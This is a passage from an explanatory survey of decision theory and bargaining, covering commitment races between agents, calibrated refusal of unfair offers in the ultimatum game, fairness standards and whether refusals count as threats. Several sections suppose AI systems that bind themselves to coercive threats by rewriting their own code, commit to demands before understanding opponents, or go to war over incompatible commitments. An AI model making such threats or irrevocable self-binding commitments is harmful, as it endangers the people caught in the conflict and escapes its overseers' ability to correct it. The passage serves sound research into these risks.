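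### Commitment races

Since transparency leaves so many equilibria, each player has a reason to commit early to the one it likes best and let the other adapt. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this can turn into a race. He uses "consequentialists" in a narrower sense than usual, for agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how they came to face their options. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and also cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless this would damage their reputation too much.

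Moving first in such a race means committing before learning of the other agent's commitment, even if the other agent committed earlier in time. Each agent learns about others and makes commitments in its own order, adapting to the commitments it has learned about so far. Suppose one program commits on Monday to demanding $9, and another, written on Friday, makes the same commitment before examining any other agent. The Friday program never adapted to the Monday program, so when they meet, both demand $9 and get nothing. Now suppose a third program predicts that a future agent will demand $9 and decides to yield to it. The third program has moved second, even though its opponent doesn't exist yet.

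An agent can therefore lose by thinking about its opponents, because it may discover a commitment and adapt to it. This gives it a reason to commit before it has thought much. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing, which makes the pot grow, or taking the larger share, which ends the game. They do best together by passing for a long time, but each wants to take the money just before the other does. Similarly, agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the others.

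Kokotajlo thinks that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so consequentialists have an incentive to do it as soon as possible. Two consequentialists that commit without knowing about each other may lock in a disaster, even if neither is greedy. He imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying slightly differently, and that go to war when they meet years later.

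One objection is that intelligent agents would see the danger and make better commitments. Kokotajlo answers that the pressure to commit early may lead them to commit before they are wise enough to choose well. Another objection is that people rarely carry out costly threats. He replies that an AI could bind itself by changing its own code, and might be harder to retaliate against and less concerned about its reputation. He holds these claims weakly and isn't certain the problem is big, although in September 2020 he called it one of the most important things to be thinking about.

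### Can an agent refuse to race?

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents that react foolishly to an opponent that appears committed. If someone demanded $6 from him, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the person would get slightly less on average than the $5 he considers fair. Making the demand earlier wouldn't help, because he would respond the same way.

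He also doubts that whoever moves logically first must get $9, especially since this could favour the agent with less computing power. An agent too weak to simulate its opponent can't adapt to what it would do, while a stronger agent can simulate the weaker one, see that it won't yield, and so yield itself. He had similarly doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew everything about each other would have to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and this led him to develop the first version of his decision theory.

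Kokotajlo agreed that an agent like this could handle the situation, but pointed out that it isn't a consequentialist in his sense, because it sometimes turns down money after hearing the demand. He worries about AI systems that are consequentialists in that sense. Developers might build them according to CDT, EDT or standard game theory, or a system might pick up such habits early and enter a race before it is sophisticated enough to adopt a better policy.

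Wei Dai, who formulated updateless decision theory, was less sure that a good solution exists even in principle. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one particular game, but Dai didn't know how to turn this into a general decision theory, even informally. He thought the answer might instead be that every agent tries to win the race as cleverly as it can, perhaps while also trading and cooperating. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic problem he couldn't solve, and said he had only been describing properties that a solution would need.

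Another commenter objected that refusing bad terms deters only opponents that respond to incentives. An opponent might reason that compromising would lose it bargaining power, and so commit to demanding $9 whatever anyone else does. If it then meets an agent committed to resisting unfair demands, both lose. The opponent's commitment need not have been stupid, since it may have looked worthwhile before the opponent knew whom it would meet.

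Kokotajlo replied that an agent isn't exploited if its opponent doesn't benefit, which matches the fourth sense of "exploitable" described earlier. He accepted that the agent could still do badly against opponents that had already committed to harsh demands.

How often this happens depends on what agents expect of each other. As with low offers to strangers, committing to demand $9 beats an even split only if more than five in nine opponents give in. Kokotajlo similarly argues that agents have a very strong incentive to commit to exploitative demands if they expect to meet consequentialists, but that this incentive reverses if they expect to meet many agents with defences against exploitation.

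He suspects that no simple rule like CDT, EDT or updateless choice would do well in a realistic world of agents that learn about each other and modify themselves. Many humans might do better than any such rule. He suggests several partial remedies:

- An agent could check its plans with a classifier trained to recognise exploitation, though a clever opponent might find cases that the classifier misses.
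- It could put off thinking about what hostile agents might commit to until it understands bargaining better.
- It could learn from the norms that human cultures have developed for dealing with oaths, promises and competing ideas of fairness.

Overall, Kokotajlo expects advanced AI systems to handle such conflicts better than people do, though he is not confident enough to stop working on the problem. Dai is more pessimistic. He argues that people often give in to threats, and that an AI that learned from people or deferred to them might do the same. An exploiter could then demand that its victims build an AI loyal to the exploiter, which would remove the practical limits on how much human exploiters can take.

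### Does updateless choice solve the problem?

An updateless agent already follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything. Martín Soto argued in 2024 that this only moves the problem of racing to commit into the agent's prior, the beliefs from which it evaluates policies.

He starts from counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, they ask the agent for $100. On tails, they pay the agent $1,000 if they predict that it would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing heads. CDT and EDT agents would like to commit beforehand to paying, but if they haven't committed, they refuse once they see heads.

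A mathematical fact can replace the coin flip, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd. An agent that doesn't know the answer has reason to adopt the policy of paying. If it works out the digit and acts on the answer, it may refuse to pay and lose the benefit of the policy. But knowing more mathematics is useful for other things. Soto concludes that every agent faces a trade-off between letting its actions depend on new information and keeping the strategic advantage of ignoring it.

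The demand-or-yield game shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its opponent has irrevocably committed to demanding $9. Otherwise, the opponent will predict the agent's policy and respond optimally. If the agent commits to demanding $9, it expects 0.5 × $9, or $4.50. If its policy is to wait and adapt, it gets only $1, because even an uncommitted opponent will foresee this and demand $9. The agent therefore commits. If its opponent has the same beliefs and reasons the same way, it commits too, and both get nothing. Each chose the best policy given its prior, and because both are updateless, neither has a reason to reconsider when it learns that the other has committed. Each would have preferred to wait only if it had thought the chance of facing a committed opponent was above 8/9.

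Soto doesn't think an agent can avoid this problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on everything it has learned, the agent has already lost the strategic advantage. If it doesn't, the agent is updateless. He thinks FDT has the same difficulty, because an FDT agent also needs prior beliefs about how its decisions relate to those of other agents.

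Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent can still learn. It can respond to new information in whatever way its earlier self would have wanted, so it should never need to stay ignorant. In the example above, the agent could plan to yield to opponents that committed without regard to its policy and demand $9 from those that adapt to it. By the agent's own prior, this plan earns $5 on average (half the time $1, half the time $9), compared with $4.50 for always demanding $9.

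Soto agreed that updateless agents can make such plans, but argued that which information an agent should respond to depends on its beliefs. For example, the plan to yield to unconditional demanders works only if opponents don't become unconditional demanders to exploit it. Agents with different priors will disagree about how likely opponents are to do this, choose incompatible plans, and end up in conflict.

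Another suggestion is that an agent should be updateless about observations but not about the results of calculation. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and can still take one box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. The commenter who proposed this accepted that the agent would lose money in the pi version of counterfactual mugging, but doubted that such cases are common. Soto answered that bargaining could produce situations with the same structure. He also questioned whether observation and calculation can be sharply separated, and whether other agents would give up the advantages of ignoring what they had calculated.

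Others propose choosing a decision procedure for its effect on opponents, much as players choose programs in Tennenholtz's setting. Each agent would first try to agree on a plan that is good for both. If the opponent had instead committed to a demand, the agent would refuse to give in often enough to make the opponent regret that commitment, so an opponent that foresaw this would do better to cooperate. Soto replied that the opponent might have a different idea of a good plan and punish anyone who departed from its plan.

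Greater intelligence may not resolve this either. Soto contrasts beating a human at Go, which gets easier as a system improves, with beating a copy of oneself, which doesn't. More capable agents might find better ways to coordinate, but they would also be better at taking a little more than their share. He gave a less than 50% chance that most superintelligent systems would settle on the same degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily without commitment races.

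## Refusing unfair offers with a calibrated probability

Yudkowsky was applying a general rule for answering unfair offers when he said he would give in to a demand for $6 slightly less than five times in six. Arbital's page on the ultimatum game, last updated in 2016, explains the reasoning, which he had suggested in private discussion.

The responder first decides what offer would be fair, here $5. If it refused everything below $5, it would get nothing from a proposer whose idea of fairness differed from its own by a cent. If it accepted everything, it would get only $1 from a proposer that predicted this. So it always accepts $5 or more and sometimes refuses lower offers.

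To find out how often, compare what the proposer can expect from each offer. A fair offer brings it $5, and an offer of x brings it (10 − x) · a(x) on average. The lower offer is worse for the proposer if

(10 − x) · a(x) < 5,

so the responder should accept with a probability just below 5/(10 − x). This limit is 5/6 for an offer of $4 and 5/9 for an offer of $1.

Arbital's page gives (5/(10 − x))^1.01 as an example probability of accepting an unfair offer of x. The exponent makes this slightly smaller than 5/(10 − x), so the proposer's expected payoff is 5 · (5/(10 − x))^0.01, which falls slowly as the offer falls.

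| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.000 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.991 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.983 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.977 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.971 | $0.55 |

(Arbital gives $4.98 and $3.32 for the $4 offer because it rounds the probability to 83% first.)

The rule only has to stop the proposer from gaining by making a low offer. It isn't meant to even out their losses, and the responder still loses far more from a low offer than the proposer does. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes a version from one of Yudkowsky's novels, in which children learn that refusing is not retaliation. A low offer may be an honest mistake, so the responder reduces the proposer's expected payoff only as much as it needs to.

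### Why the proposer's payoff has to fall with the offer

If the responder accepted with a probability of exactly 5/(10 − x), the proposer would expect $5 from every offer up to $5 and have no reason to prefer the fair one. A commenter on *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* proposed a similar rule. In the post's four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose an agent thinks 12 each is fair and its opponent wants 13, leaving the agent 11. Under the commenter's rule, the agent would accept 80% of the time and otherwise fall back on mutual defection, which pays 8 each. The opponent then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12. The objection was that the agent does worse than the fair outcome while its opponent does not. If the agent accepts slightly less often, the opponent does worse too.

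An indifferent proposer may also choose the offer that is worst for the responder. Another commenter imagines "pirates", who maximise their own payoff but break ties by choosing whatever is worst for the other player. A pirate would offer as little as possible to a responder that leaves it indifferent, but even a tiny penalty for low offers would make it offer $5.

Deterring "petty sadists", who would pay a little to make the other player lose money, requires a larger penalty. Under Arbital's formula, offering $1 instead of $5 costs the proposer 3 cents and the responder $4.45 on average. A proposer willing to pay one cent to cost the responder a dollar would therefore prefer to offer $1. Raising the exponent from 1.01 to 1.1 increases the proposer's cost to 29 cents, and the responder still accepts $1 about 52% of the time.

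The proposer's expected payoff should also keep falling as the offer gets worse. If every low offer had an expected payoff of $4.98, a proposer that was going to offer $4 anyway, perhaps because it considers $4 fair, could offer $1 instead without reducing its expected payoff.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) considers a related case in which two sides each claim a share of a pie before seeing the other's claim. If one side destroys only what the other takes beyond 49%, the other can claim 70% without risk. It still gets 49% against this opponent, and it gets 70% against one that asks for only 30%. The post proposes destroying a little more the further one's own share falls short, so that an excessive claim leaves the side that made it with less than 49%.

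### Samin's extension to other games

Mikhail Samin presented the rule in 2024 as a way to give in to threats without encouraging them. His version applies to any game in which a player can work out what the other side stands to gain. Let F be what the demander would get from a fair agreement, G what it gets if the other player gives in, and L what it gets if the other player refuses. Making the demand is worse for it than the fair agreement if the other player gives in with a probability below

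(F − L)/(G − L).

In the ultimatum game, F is 5, G is 10 − x and L is 0, which gives the limit derived above.

The probability of giving in can be much higher when refusal would hurt the demander badly. In Samin's version of Chicken, each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. Samin treats a coin toss to decide who swerves as the fair outcome, which gives each driver an average of 2. If one driver commits to going straight, the other can swerve 97% of the time. The committed driver then averages 1.85, less than the coin toss would give. The other driver loses about 4 on average, but would lose 100 by never swerving.

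Samin expects agents that follow this rule to receive few threats, because anyone who can predict them does slightly better by asking for a fair deal.

### Comparison with a fixed threshold

A responder that refuses everything below $5 also gives the proposer no reason to offer less. If the proposer predicts accurately and wants only money, both policies earn the responder $5. They differ when the proposer offers less anyway. The responder then earns an average of $3.33 from a $4 offer under the calibrated rule and nothing under the fixed threshold.

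The disadvantage of the calibrated rule is that a small error can make a low offer look profitable. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* points out that the rule can't get a rational proposer to offer more than a fixed threshold would, and that it gives an optimistic proposer an excuse to try a low offer. For example, a proposer that thinks a $1 offer has a 60% chance of acceptance, when the real chance is 55%, expects $5.40 instead of the $5 from an even split, so it makes the offer. Under a fixed threshold, the responder always refuses $1, so a proposer would make this mistake only if it put the chance of acceptance above 5/9.

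Which policy earns more depends on why proposers make low offers. Stubborn proposers would offer $4 whatever the responder's policy. Opportunists would offer $5 to a responder with a fixed threshold, but $4 to one using the calibrated rule. Compared with the fixed threshold, the calibrated rule gains $3.33 from each stubborn proposer and loses $1.67 on each opportunist, so it does better if stubborn proposers are more than half as common as opportunists. If the low offer is $1, the gain is only $0.55 and the loss is $4.45, so stubborn proposers would have to be about eight times as common as opportunists. The calibrated rule is therefore easier to justify when offers are slightly unfair than when they are very unfair.

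*Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims* raises a similar doubt about voters who threaten to support a candidate's rival. If each voter threatens to defect with a probability of one third, the threat seems no stronger than one from a group a third of the size whose members are all certain to defect. In the ultimatum game, a proposer that already expects to lose by offering $4 doesn't need a stronger threat to deter it. But a candidate may lose other votes by granting the demand, so a weaker threat may not persuade her.

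Refusing more often can also reduce the responder's earnings. Another commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asks why the responder shouldn't demand more by accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share it is offered. The proposer's best whole-dollar offer would then be $7, but the responder would accept it only 49% of the time and average $3.43. Yudkowsky's rule avoids this loss by always accepting fair offers.

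### When some responders accept anything

So far, the proposer has known which policy it faces. Suppose instead that a share q of responders accept anything, the rest follow a common rule, and the proposer cannot tell them apart. An offer of x then has an overall chance of acceptance of q + (1 − q) · a(x), where a(x) is the probability that one of the others accepts. To deter the offer, this total must stay below 5/(10 − x), so the others must accept with a probability of less than

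(5/(10 − x) − q)/(1 − q).

With q = 0.1, the limit for an offer of $1 is (0.556 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 51%. The table gives the limits for three values of q.

| Offer | q = 0 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 83.3% | 81.5% | 66.7% |
| $3 | 71.4% | 68.3% | 42.9% |
| $2 | 62.5% | 58.3% | 25.0% |
| $1 | 55.6% | 50.6% | 11.1% |

The adjustment for q = 0.1 is small, but if the other responders kept to Arbital's formula instead, the proposer would expect about $5.37 from offering $1 and would offer it to everyone. The formula leaves so little margin that $1 becomes the better offer even when fewer than one in a hundred responders accept every offer.

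As q rises, the others have to refuse more often to deter a $1 offer. Once q exceeds 5/9, as calculated earlier, the proposer gains by offering $1 even if all the others refuse. Refusing then costs each of them a dollar without changing the offers anyone receives, so a responder that cares only about money would do better to accept.

Arbital's page gives a similar example with "doves", who accept low offers more readily than other responders. If most responders accept $3 with 70% probability, the proposer expects $4.90 from offering it. If doves accept it with 90% probability, the proposer expects $6.30 from offering it to a dove. Offering $3 to everyone then earns more on average than offering $5 if more than one responder in 14 is a dove. Arbital suggests this may be why people refuse low offers more often than the rule recommends.

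A fixed threshold is simpler here. A responder that always refuses less than $5 only needs to know that q is below 5/9. A calibrated responder needs a good estimate of q to accept as often as possible without encouraging low offers.

The responders who accept anything benefit from the others' refusals. *Dignity and the Value of Rejecting Profitable but Insulting Offers* (Athanasiou, London and Zollman, 2015) models this with "Hobbesians", who care only about money, and "Kantians", who refuse offers so low that accepting would be degrading. In a single game, a Hobbesian can get the same larger offers as a Kantian, but only if there are enough real Kantians in the population. Hobbesians may therefore want to encourage Kantian values in other people. Athanasiou and colleagues also explore why a community of Hobbesians would want to write the Kantian view into law.

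This gives each responder a reason to let others refuse low offers. When an occasional low offer arrives, the Hobbesian accepts it and earns more than the Kantian, who refuses it and gets nothing.

### Nature and devices

The "5%-Bot" described earlier is an unconditional demander, or "rock". Refusing its offer won't get a better one from it, but always accepting could give someone a reason to build more such bots.

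Arbital distinguishes a robot that somebody designed from a natural feature of the environment. A farmer shouldn't reject a poor harvest as if it were an unfair offer. Nobody made the soil poor expecting farmers to put up with it, and refusing the grain won't improve it. But someone who builds a machine that offers everyone $1 does so because they expect people to accept and leave them $9.

The same applies when the proposer faces a robot that refuses anything below $9. Arbital's page recommends offering $9 at most 55% of the time, so that the robot's builder expects no more than $4.95. If proposers always gave in, other agents could turn themselves into the same simple robot and collect $9 too.

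Samin thinks an agent should treat a stone with "Threat" written on it the same way as a person making that threat, even though the stone can't respond. One reader objected that a driver would obviously swerve to avoid a boulder rolling down a hill, or an animal too simple to predict anyone's behaviour. If so, intelligent agents have an incentive to appear just as unresponsive.

Samin replied that the agent should swerve for a boulder nobody sent, but not for one that somebody set rolling because they expected drivers to swerve. Another reader added that the opponent is whoever sent the boulder, not the boulder itself. A company can use staff in a similar way, for example by having customer service workers turn down complaints they have no authority to settle.

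### When the two look alike

The distinction is less useful if a responder can't tell a natural offer from one made by a device. Suppose that in a share n of its encounters, the responder gets a fixed offer of $1 from nature. In the rest, it meets someone who can predict its policy and who offers $5 unless building a device that offers $1 would pay more.

If the responder accepts every fixed $1, all of these people build devices and it gets $1 each time. If it accepts only 55% of the time, building a device is slightly worse than offering $5. It then gets $5 from each potential builder and an average of $0.55 from nature. Refusing some of the time is better when

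0.55n + 5(1 − n) > 1,

which means when n is below about 90%.

Under this policy, nobody builds devices, so every fixed $1 offer the responder meets comes from nature. The responder still has to refuse 45% of these offers, because accepting them all would give builders a reason to build devices again.

If n is above 90%, the responder does better to accept everything, and the few people who build devices can profit by imitating nature.

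### Can a builder hide a device's origin?

The 2025 post on commitment races led to an argument about this. Its author claimed that rocks have no power in practice, because they are either stupid or the creations of more intelligent beings, who are then the real opponents. An intelligent agent could turn itself into a rock, but this would help only if others learned of it before making their own commitments, and they could avoid learning of it by not looking.

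A commenter defended refusal on different grounds, arguing that refusing a rock's offer punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, even if the rock itself can't decide anything. Hiding the rock's origin wouldn't work for long, in the commenter's view. If most rocks that make unfair offers were once agents trying to avoid punishment, responders would come to suspect all rocks and refuse their offers too.

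This argument is strongest when disguised devices are common. In the example above, responders should refuse some of the time if at least one encounter in ten is with a potential builder. If potential builders are rarer, responders lose more by suspecting every rock than they gain.

The author conceded that the commenter's explanation might be better than the original, and also found a possible flaw in the original. A responder could make an exception for agents that became rocks before they could learn of the exception. Yielding to these agents would earn the responder more money without encouraging any agent to become a rock, because the exception covers only agents whose decision it couldn't have influenced. But an agent could then profit from becoming a rock, provided it did so without knowing that it would profit.

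Refusal can deter such agents only if it somehow influences their decision, but they may be too simple to simulate the responder. The author at first thought such influence impossible in that case, then suggested that a complex mind may be built from simpler algorithms that a simpler mind can anticipate. The question remained open. On 13 April 2025 the author gave the original solution a 75% chance of working, and three days later wrote that commitment races "may remain a serious problem".

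### What the rule takes for granted

The responder needs to know both the fair point and what the proposer stands to gain. Suppose the responder believes there is $10 to divide when there is really $14. If the proposer offers $4 and the responder accepts 83% of the time, the proposer expects about $8.32, more than the $7 it would keep by making a fair offer. Samin advises someone who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs not to give in to threats at all.

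The randomisation also has to be believable. A responder offered $1 would gain by claiming that its dice roll came out as "accept", and a proposer that foresees this has no reason to fear a refusal. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who tried the rule at work. He told his boss that he would stay for certain if he got the top performance rating, with 90% probability if he got an average rating, 70% if below average, and 50% if he was put on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die, and stayed.

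His boss didn't see the roll. The employee had offered to fix the seed for the random number beforehand and share a hash of it, a scrambled version that the boss could check later, but the boss thought this unnecessary. A commenter warned that such a tactic might permanently damage trust outside a financial risk department like the employee's.

The rule also assumes that a proposer whose offer is refused cannot make another, either to the same responder or to a different one. If it can follow a refused $1 offer with an offer of $5, it expects 0.55 × $9 + 0.45 × $5, or about $7.20. Samin suggests refusing early offers and applying the rule only to the final one, but it may be hard to know which offer is final, or whether a better offer reflects new information or was planned from the start. The proposer also expects about $7.20 if it can make the same $1 offer to a second responder after the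 first refuses. Yudkowsky warned about this problem in his 2013 post and said that the agent must take the other side's alternatives into account.

Finally, the proposer must respond to incentives, which is the same condition that a commenter raised in the debate about commitment races.

Arbital presents the rule as an informal suggestion and says that nobody has derived a formal solution for two LDT agents from scratch. One reader of Samin's post objected that each side has the same reason to ignore the other's strategy. Calling $5 fair breaks this symmetry only if both sides have some reason to accept $5 as the standard. *Cooperative Oracles*, which formalises the idea from Yudkowsky's 2013 post, also starts from such a standard. It gives each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited.

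## Disagreement about what is fair

A responder needs a fair point before it can use calibrated refusal, and so far that point has been $5. An equal split is the obvious standard when the players differ only in who makes the offer. It is less obvious when they value money differently, because economists' general methods for finding a fair division then give results that differ from an equal split and from each other.

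### Three standards for the same $10

Two of the best-known methods are the Nash solution, which John Nash published in 1950, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution of 1975. Both depend on how much each player values every possible division and on what each player gets if there is no deal, which is called the disagreement point.

Suppose the proposer values money linearly, so $4 is worth four times as much to it as $1. The responder values an amount of money at its square root, so $4 is worth only twice as much to it as $1. Without a deal, both get nothing.

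The Nash solution maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point. (Ray and Vohra (2024) extend it to bargains in which groups of players can threaten to leave.) If the responder gets x dollars, the product is

(10 − x) · √x,

which is largest when 10 − x = 2x, so the responder gets $3.33. To see why it gets less than half, start from an equal split and move $1 to the proposer. The proposer's payoff rises by 20%, while the responder's falls by only about 11%, so the product goes up.

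The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most it could have got. The proposer's best possible payoff is 10 and the responder's is √10, so the solution requires

(10 − x)/10 = √x/√10.

The responder gets $3.82, and each player gets about 62% of its best payoff. An equal split of the money would give the responder $5.

If fairness means giving both players equal utility, the fair split depends on the scale used to measure utility. The responder gets $7.30 if its utility is written as √x but $5.37 if it is written as 2√x, although both describe the same preferences. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't change with the scale.

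Awkwardly, both solutions give the responder less because the first few dollars matter so much to it. The responder also has a reason to lie, since both solutions give it $5 if it can convince the proposer that it values money linearly. An equal split of the money removes this temptation because it doesn't depend on what the money is worth to each player.

### What an honest disagreement costs

Suppose the proposer thinks the Nash solution is fair and offers $3.33, while the responder thinks an equal split is fair. Under calibrated refusal, the responder accepts with a probability just below 5/6.67, or 75%. The proposer expects about $5 and the responder about $2.50, so on average they lose a quarter of the money, although neither was trying to exploit the other.

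The responder can't avoid this loss by making an exception for sincere proposers unless it can tell them apart from greedy ones who have learned to cite Nash. The loss shrinks as the two standards get closer. If the responder considers $3.82 fair, it can accept $3.33 almost 93% of the time, and the two players together lose about 73 cents on average.

### Yudkowsky's step-downs

Yudkowsky's 2013 post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposes a way for agents with different standards of fairness to reach a deal. In its four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the first agent considers 12 each fair but can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the second agent. The second agent may sincerely believe that 11 for the first agent and 13 for itself is fair.

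Neither agent has rewarded the other for disagreeing about what is fair. The second agent gets 11 instead of the 12 it could have had by accepting the first agent's standard, and the first gets 10 instead of the 11 it could have had by accepting the second's.

More generally, each agent lists deals it would accept, starting with the one it considers fair. The list might be (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), with the agent's own payoff first. Each step lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and its opponent's by 1. The opponent makes a similar list starting from its own fair deal, and unless one of them has a very skewed standard of fairness, they should be able to agree on a deal between their two starting points. If the terms become too lopsided, the agent stops and falls back on mutual defection.

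Yudkowsky argues that this gives both sides a reason to be honest. An agent gets less by claiming more against an opponent whose list is fixed. An agent that relaxes its own standard does worse on average against opponents that would exploit it. But the list must not offer larger concessions to opponents that claim more, because then they would all claim more.

The same idea works for the $10 if the players can agree to leave some of it unclaimed. Suppose the responder will take less than $5 only if the proposer's share also falls below $5 by a certain penalty for each dollar the responder gives up. The proposer applies the same rule, starting from its preferred split of $6.67 for itself and $3.33 for the responder. The best deal that satisfies both rules depends on the size of the penalty.

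| Penalty per dollar given up | Proposer gets | Responder gets | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| 10 cents | $4.81 | $3.15 | $2.04 |
| 50 cents | $3.33 | $1.67 | $5.00 |

A larger penalty deters skewed claims more strongly but wastes more money when the disagreement is sincere.

### Armstrong's alternative

The researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested in the comments that each player should get what the other considers its fair share. In the four-round game, the agents would get 11 and 12, instead of 10 and 11 under the deal. The table's first row shows the result for the $10. The responder thinks the proposer deserves $5 and the proposer thinks the responder deserves $3.33, so they get those amounts.

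The two players could reach this outcome on average in an ordinary ultimatum game. If the proposer offers $4 instead of $3.33, a calibrated responder accepts just under five times in six. The proposer still expects about $5, but the responder now expects $3.33 instead of $2.50. Part of the loss in the earlier example therefore occurs because the proposer offers exactly what it considers fair, without allowing for the chance of a refusal.

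Under Armstrong's rule, a player gains nothing by claiming a larger share, because a player's standard determines only what the other player gets. He also pointed out that no rule can do better without giving someone more than the other player considers fair. With these standards, the proposer can get at most $5 and the responder at most $3.33, so at least $1.67 must be wasted. When each player's standard favours that player, no division can use all the money and satisfy both.

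Another commenter connected the two schemes. Suppose each agent caps the other's payoff, with the cap a function of its own payoff. If both functions are increasing, both agents are protected, and each has an incentive to minimize its own penalty. In the limit, each gets what the other considers fair, minus a vanishingly small amount.

If the penalty is removed completely, however, a player loses nothing by setting the other's share low, so the "pirates" described earlier would do so out of spite. A player could also use its standard as a threat, for instance by announcing that the responder's fair share is $1 unless the responder agrees to a larger share for the proposer. The reply was that every system has this weakness if players can negotiate about their standards. Even if a coin toss decided which player dictates the outcome, each could promise to be a kinder dictator in return for the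 same promise from the other.

Yudkowsky worried about populations that contain a few pushovers. Without a penalty, a player that claims $9 still gets $5 from anyone who believes in an equal split, and $9 from a pushover. Everyone therefore has a reason to claim $9. But when two such players meet, each gets only the $1 that the other considers fair, and $8 is lost. He concluded that the penalty must be steep enough that a few pushovers don't make skewed claims worthwhile.

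### Garrabrant's fair sets

Scott Garrabrant's *Cooperative Oracles* turns the idea into a formal procedure. A player's fair set contains every outcome except those in which that player feels exploited, so it may include some in which the player exploits others. The procedure considers only the outcomes in every player's fair set and picks one that is Pareto optimal among them, meaning that none of the others is better for one player without being worse for another.

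This would be useless if the sets had nothing in common, so Garrabrant restricts which sets are allowed. Whatever the other players do, a player must have some response that leaves it feeling unexploited. If it has several, any mixture of them must also be acceptable, and its acceptable responses can't change abruptly as the others' behaviour changes. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one outcome is in every fair set. The responder in an ultimatum game can easily meet the first requirement because it can always refuse, which leaves the proposer with nothing too.

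In one of his examples, two players each choose a probability of cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where full cooperation gives both a payoff of 1. Each thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, for payoffs of 1.1 to itself and 0.8 to the other. For every unit its own payoff falls below 1.1, it requires the other's to fall 0.1 units below 0.8. In the best outcome acceptable to both, each cooperates about 77% of the time and gets about 0.77. Each would have done better by accepting the other's standard, which offered it 0.8.

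If each player instead objects only to getting less than the other, the acceptable outcomes are those in which they cooperate equally often, and the procedure picks full cooperation.

The procedure guarantees that the players reach an agreement and that nobody feels exploited by their own standard, but it doesn't test whether those standards are reasonable. In another example, one player feels fairly treated whenever it cooperates, whatever the other does. Every outcome in which it cooperates is then Pareto optimal, from full cooperation to complete exploitation, and the choice among them is arbitrary. The procedure also treats each outcome as either fair or unfair, and when a reader asked whether it could handle degrees of unfairness, Garrabrant didn't see how it could.

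### Is refusing an unfair offer a threat?

Many defenders of logical decision theory advise agents both to refuse unfair offers and to ignore threats. Participants in an online discussion in July 2026 debated whether this is consistent. From the proposer's side, a policy of refusing anything below $5 looks a lot like a threat. The proposer wanted to keep $9 and had no wish to hurt anyone, but the responder promises to leave both of them with nothing unless the proposer offers at least $5. If agents should ignore threats, it seems the proposer should offer $1 anyway.

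One test for a threat is whether carrying it out would harm whoever makes it. Someone who says "do the dishes or I'll leave you" is making a threat if they would rather stay, but not if they would prefer to leave. Refusing an offer of $1 or $8 costs the responder that money, so either refusal counts as a threat. But if a responder has a debt so pressing that anything less than $8 is useless to it, it loses nothing useful by turning down $5, so that refusal is not a threat, even though the responder is demanding most of the money.

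Another test of whether an act is a threat is whether the agent would still do it if doing so couldn't influence anyone. A responder that cares only about money would then have no reason to refuse, so its refusal counts as a threat, while a responder with enough pride would refuse anyway, so its refusal doesn't. But this test rewards agents for coming to actually want to carry out destructive acts, since their demands would then no longer count as threats.

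One could also compare the outcome of an act with what would have happened if the two had never met. A blackmailer who publishes a secret leaves the victim worse off than that, whereas a responder that refuses $1 leaves the proposer with nothing, the same as if there had been no game. This test matches the intuition that refusing to trade is different from blackmail, but by the same test a responder may refuse anything below $9. It would also be wrong for a householder to warn burglars that she will call the police, since a burglar she reports ends up worse off than if he had never come.

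| | Harms its author | Done only to influence the other | Leaves the other worse off than no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing offers below $5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refusing offers below $9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publishing a blackmail victim's secret | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting a burglar | No | No | Yes |

None of these tests separates the responder that holds out for $5 from the one that holds out for $9. A participant in the discussion proposed asking whether the wider culture regards the consequence as legitimate, which does separate them. By that test, a responder that refuses less than $5 is defending its fair share, while one that refuses less than $9 is trying to take more. But the test depends on knowing which split is fair, so it can't help players who disagree about that.

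Treating every refusal as a threat isn't workable, because a responder that may never make threats would then have to accept any offer. It seems more useful to drop the general rule against giving in to threats and ask what a policy of giving in would encourage. A proposer that gives in to a minimum, whether $9 or $5, encourages responders to demand that much, which is a problem only if it is more than their fair share.

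### The ROSE value

The Nash solution itself can reward threats, because it depends on what happens if there is no deal. Suppose both players value money linearly, so the solution would normally give them $5 each. The responder then acquires a device that would destroy $4 of the proposer's savings if they don't agree. The disagreement point is now −4 for the proposer and 0 for the responder, so the solution maximises (14 − x) · x, where x is the responder's share. The responder therefore gets $7, a gain of $2, without having to use the device.

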